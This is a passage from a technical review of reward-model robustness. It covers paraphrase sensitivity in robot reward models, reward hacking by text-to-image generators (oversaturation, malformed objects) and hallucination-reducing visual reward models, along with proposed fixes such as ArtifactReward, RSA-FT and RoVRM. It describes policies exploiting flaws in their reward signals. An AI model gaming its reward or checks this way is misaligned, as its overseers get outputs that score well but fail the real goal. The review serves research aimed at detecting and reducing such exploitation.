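A reward model should change its score when the instruction names a different object, but not when the same instruction is reworded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of rewording with 2,390 videos of real robots and 21,673 paraphrased instructions. Some paraphrases replace words with synonyms, some rearrange the sentence, and some describe the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse. The models rated progress from 1 to 5. The table shows how often a model gave the same video both a failing rating (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5), depending on the wording.

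| Model | Synonyms | Rearranged | Result or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 15% | 19% | 26% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion | 3% | 10% | 11% |

Larger models were not reliably more stable. When 11 models each had to select the best of 20 attempts at a task, the rate of contradictions correlated at 0.88 with how far the selected attempt fell short of the best one. Part of this correlation may reflect general ability, because a weak model can be both inconsistent and inaccurate. But the same pattern held among three models with nearly equal average errors.

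Demo2Reward uses the model in the second row of the table, but asks it for a yes-or-no answer instead of a rating. Tuning the instruction is worthwhile because the model's scores depend on the wording. Tuning also avoids contradictory rewards for the same behaviour, because the policy trains with a single fixed instruction.

Tuning an instruction leaves the reward model sensitive to wording and may hide that sensitivity. Demo2Reward picks the best of up to about 1,000 wordings using clips from three demonstrations, so some of the chosen wording's apparent accuracy is probably luck. A policy optimized against that wording can then exploit errors that another wording would not share. Nobody seems to have measured how much paraphrasing a tuned instruction changes the scores. A soft prompt could have the same weakness if training always pairs it with the same sentence.

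Using several wordings at once is a possible remedy. Jeung and colleagues found that averaging a model's scores over five rewordings reduced both contradictions and errors, though some contradictions remained. This is an ensemble whose members share all their weights and differ only in their prompts. It needs no extra storage, but each wording needs a separate pass through the model. Gumbsch and colleagues produced several tuned instructions for two tasks but used them separately, so it is unknown whether averaging their scores would give a reward that is harder to exploit.

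Training can also reduce the sensitivity directly. Jeung and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with the loss

prediction loss + λ · (variance of the scores across paraphrases)

This is similar to the consistency training that Wu and colleagues used for paraphrased text answers. Contradictions on the result-or-action paraphrases fell from 20% to 6%. The smaller RoboReward model started from the same network and had no such penalty, but its rate was 9%, so training on labelled robot videos may account for much of the improvement.

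Stability under paraphrasing also does not prevent the drawer error. The larger RoboReward model was among the most stable in the paraphrase test, yet in experiments by Luo and colleagues, training against it raised wrong-object failures by 11.6 points.

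## Experiments with image generators and multimodal assistants

No program can fully check whether a picture is good, so researchers who train image generators use learned rewards that each cover part of an image's quality. To detect exploitation of these rewards, they check whether other measures of quality fall as the reward being optimized rises.

### How image generators exploit their rewards

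*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with three rewards. HPS predicts which image people would prefer. GDino uses an object detector to check whether the image contains what the prompt asks for. ORM is a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt.

Training on each reward mostly improved the scores most similar to that reward. With HPS, the images became colourful and oversaturated and matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. With GDino or ORM, the generator produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, and aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier gains, but the images still looked oversaturated.

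All these runs also produced malformed objects, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. HPS and GDino measure different things, but neither reliably penalizes such artifacts, so combining them doesn't help. An ensemble of text reward models that all overrate long answers has the same problem.

To measure this weakness, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artifacts. In the accuracy figures below, a tie counts as half correct.

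| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did about as well as guessing. GDino gave equal scores to 71% of all pairs and was right in 78% of the rest. Because of the ties, a generator trained on GDino would usually gain no reward by removing an artifact.

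### A reward made by rewriting a prompt

ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the remedy that Hong, Kao and colleagues propose. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is

P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The method changes only the wording of the question, as in the tuned instructions for robots. In each round, an automatic search collects images that the current prompt misjudges, analyses the errors and proposes new wordings. It keeps the wordings that give the correct labels the highest probability. The search needs only about 200 labelled images. One resulting prompt lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of test images, so the 80% accuracy may be somewhat inflated.

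The researchers then added ArtifactReward to the existing rewards and repeated the training. GPT-4o judged the images on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter generator:

| Training reward | Realism | Match to prompt | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.416 | 0.653 |
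| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.426 | 0.582 |
| GDino | 0.517 | 0.445 | 0.544 |
| GDino and ArtifactReward | 0.630 | 0.447 | 0.547 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.570 | 0.478 | 0.676 |
| HPS, GDino and ArtifactReward | 0.647 | 0.478 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS alone made the images more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt than before training. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism well above its starting value but removed about 70% of the aesthetic gain. Some of that loss may be desirable, since HPS gives higher scores to oversaturated colours. Faithfulness to the prompt remained slightly below its starting value.

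The 1-billion-parameter generator started from much lower scores, and every reward improved all three. HPS alone raised its realism from 0.355 to 0.452, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.576. Exploiting a reward can therefore produce visible artifacts while average quality improves.

The size of the benefit varies across other benchmarks. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports that, for the larger generator trained on HPS, ArtifactReward raised a faithfulness score based on a multimodal judge from 0.854 to 1.068. On the LMM4LMM benchmark, it changed the larger generator's scores for image quality and match to the prompt by less than 0.01.

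These judges are all AI models. Hong, Kao and colleagues show example images with fewer artifacts, but they don't report how many artifacts people found before and after. A generator could also learn to exploit ArtifactReward, which scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. The higher realism scores from GPT-4o suggest this was not a serious problem in these runs.

### Smoothing the reward

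Diffusion models, another kind of image generator, start from random noise and remove it step by step. Some training methods calculate how each pixel affects the reward model's score, then work back through the generator to find which weight changes would raise the score. This calculation provides very precise information about the reward model's errors.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare the resulting exploitation to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image fool a classifier. Their method, RSA-FT, replaces the score of an image y for prompt x with the lowest score among nearly identical images:

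smoothed reward = min r(x, y + δ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ ≈ r(x, y) − ρ‖g‖

Here δ is a small change to the image, ρ limits its size, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the image. Suppose one image scores 3.0 with a gradient of length 100, and another scores 2.8 with a gradient of length 10. With ρ = 0.01, their smoothed scores are 2.0 and 2.7, so the second image now ranks higher.

In each training step, RSA-FT slightly shifts both the generated image and the generator's weights in the directions that lower the image's score fastest. It calculates the gradient at this shifted point and uses it to update the original weights. The reward model stays unchanged.

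Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to several existing training methods, using HPS as the reward. Of these, AlignProp with Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved the most. PickScore and ImageReward, two other reward models, were not used in training.

| Training | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

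Ordinary AlignProp raised HPS and lowered PickScore, a sign of mild exploitation. With RSA-FT, all three scores rose, and HPS rose far more than under ordinary training. RSA-FT therefore seems to have made the optimization itself more effective, in addition to any protection against exploitation. Its gains were much smaller with stronger training methods such as ReFL, where PickScore rose from 21.96 to 22.13.

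In one training run, PickScore tended to be lower when the reward was more sensitive to small image changes (correlation −0.80). Both could have drifted as training continued, so the correlation doesn't show that this sensitivity caused the exploitation. In a test with two larger generators, 17 people preferred the look of the RSA-FT images in 57 to 65% of comparisons. Kim and Sim consider this study too small for firm conclusions.

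A small adapter on the reward model could correct errors that RSA-FT misses. RSA-FT targets errors that depend on tiny details of an image, and it needs no new labels. But if HPS rises steadily with colour saturation, its gradient is the same at the shifted point, so the generator still learns to oversaturate. An adapter trained on pairs in which people preferred the less saturated image could correct this bias, but it might leave the reward model sensitive to tiny changes. The two approaches could work together, though Kim and Sim did not test this.

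### Text preferences for assistants that see images

Assistants that answer questions about images often describe things that are not there. A reward model could discourage this, but people have labelled far fewer preferences for images than for text. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *RoVRM*, therefore trained a visual reward model in three phases, starting from LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters:

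1. Train on about 20,000 text-only comparisons.
2. Train on about 10,000 comparisons in which a written caption replaces the image.
3. Train on comparisons with the images themselves, from a dataset of about 83,000.

For the first two phases, the researchers selected comparisons that resembled those in the next phase. They judged resemblance by how each comparison would change the weights of a temporary reward model trained with LoRA. The paper mentions LoRA only for this selection step and doesn't specify which parameters of the final reward model were trainable. The learning rates, between 0.000001 and 0.00002, are more typical of full fine-tuning than of LoRA. RoVRM is therefore not evidence for parameter-efficient reward models.

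The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter assistant. The first measure is the percentage of answers on the AMBER benchmark that contain invented content. The second is the quality score that GPT-4 gives the assistant's answers on LLaVA-Bench.

| Reward model's training data | Best-of-8: invented content | Best-of-8: quality | PPO: invented content | PPO: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 37.1 | 66.7 | 37.1 | 66.7 |
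| Images only | 29.0 | 73.6 | 29.1 | 72.8 |
| All three phases, selected data | 23.9 | 82.0 | 23.4 | 78.3 |
| All three phases, unselected data | 25.1 | 80.6 | 32.2 | 75.2 |

The selected text data helped under both best-of-8 and PPO. Human raters preferred the PPO answers trained with RoVRM in 69 comparisons and those trained with the image-only reward model in 38, with 52 ties. Best-of-8 is not a sufficient test on its own. Under best-of-8, the reward model trained on unselected data (last row) reduced invented content nearly as much as the full method, but under PPO it did worse than the image-only model. Best-of-8 keeps outputs close to those of the original model, with a KL divergence of at most about 1.2 nats.

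An assistant can also avoid inventing objects by mentioning fewer of them. Training a 13-billion-parameter assistant with PPO and the image-only reward model reduced the share of answers with invented content from 37.2% to 23.2%, but the share of objects in the images that the answers mentioned also fell, from 50.6% to 41.1%. With RoVRM, only 19.5% of answers had invented content, and the answers still mentioned 47.7% of the objects.

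Wang, Gan and colleagues report that RoVRM reduced overoptimization during PPO, but they chose the final checkpoint by its reward on validation prompts, which can favour an overoptimized policy.

### Merging a text reward model into a vision-language model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, skipped training altogether. They combined a text reward model with a vision-language model that had started from the same language model. If W₀ holds the original weights, one of their methods, task arithmetic, calculates

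W = W₀ + λ(W_vision − W₀) + λ(W_reward − W₀)

where λ controls how much of each change to keep. The merged model takes its image-processing parts from the vision-language model and its reward head from the text reward model. The researchers tested it on pairs from VL-RewardBench and used it for best-of-8 on two sets of questions about images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Scoring method | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro |
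|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 |
| Vision-language model alone | 42.9 | 46.4 | 28.8 |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 | 42.6 | 29.8 |
| Merged by weighted average | 51.0 | 54.7 | 27.8 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 57.9 | 59.0 | 31.0 |

Both original models did worse than random choice on the first two tests, while the model merged by task arithmetic did better than random choice on all three. Its TextVQA accuracy fell to 38.7% without the image, so it was using the image. On MMMU-Pro it did slightly better without the image, which suggests its small gain there came from judging the text.

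These tests go beyond ranking fixed pairs only by adding best-of-8 sampling. Li, Lin and colleagues did not run PPO because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to training settings. It is therefore unknown whether a policy could exploit conflicts between the two sets of merged weights.

### LoRA on image reward models

LoRA might help an image reward model keep the visual skills it learned in pretraining. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Before preference training, the model chose the correct description of an image in 85.4% of cases, averaged over tests of composition, position and counting. Fully training its last nine language layers on human preferences raised its preference accuracy from 55.3% to 66.3%, but lowered its score on the visual tests to 78.4%.

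LoRA of rank 8 on the same layers preserved slightly more visual understanding but gave lower preference accuracy. Rank 2 preserved more visual understanding than rank 8, though still well short of the original model's level, and lowered preference accuracy further. Averaging the weights of the trained and original models didn't help either.

Changing the data worked better. Su and colleagues divide the reward into a part a(y) that depends only on the image and a part s(x, y) that depends on how well the image matches the prompt. When two images share a prompt, the difference in reward is

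a(y⁺) − a(y⁻) + s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)

A reward model can rank such a pair correctly by looks alone. They therefore added pairs with one image and two prompts, only one of which describes it correctly. The image-only part then cancels, leaving

s(x⁺, y) − s(x⁻, y)

With these pairs, the score on the visual tests returned to 85.3% and preference accuracy stayed at 66.3%. However, accuracy on one test of spatial relations fell further, from 78.9% to 74.5%.

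The researchers then optimized image generators against this reward model and measured how often the images contained the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. With best-of-50, the rate was 64.5% for one generator and 78.1% for another, compared with 62.4% and 75.7% for the next-best rewards. Reinforcement learning also worked better with this reward model than with the other rewards. But the model had nine fully trained layers, and Su and colleagues did not optimize against their LoRA versions.

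In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a LoRA reward model to guide image generation. Their model, LLaVA-Reward, has a 4.2-billion-parameter backbone with LoRA of rank 128. They also trained the layer that passes image features to the language model, and a reward head that attends to those features. In a test of whether reward models rate images without artifacts higher, the LoRA version scored 91.1% and a fully fine-tuned version scored 86.3%. The paper gives only one learning rate, 0.0002. If they also used it for full fine-tuning, it may have been too high for a fair comparison.

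For the optimization test, a diffusion model generated four images at once. During generation, the method repeatedly dropped low-scoring versions and copied high-scoring ones. The table shows the average score in percent on the same kind of object test that Su and colleagues used.

| Reward guiding generation | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 56.3 |
| CLIPScore | 56.2 | 59.2 |
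| ImageReward | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| LLaVA-Reward | 62.2 | 64.5 |

LLaVA-Reward did best, but its lead over ImageReward was small, and the two differ in backbone and reward head as well as in their use of LoRA. With only four candidates, the optimization was also mild. Zhou and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning or guide generation with their fully fine-tuned version, so the results do not show whether LoRA made the reward harder to exploit.

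It is hard to find experiments that optimize a generator against an image reward model adapted with soft prompts or inserted adapters. Studies that put LoRA on the generator don't test this, because they leave the reward model unchanged. A direct test would train the same generator against LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of one reward model, and have people judge the images as training continues.
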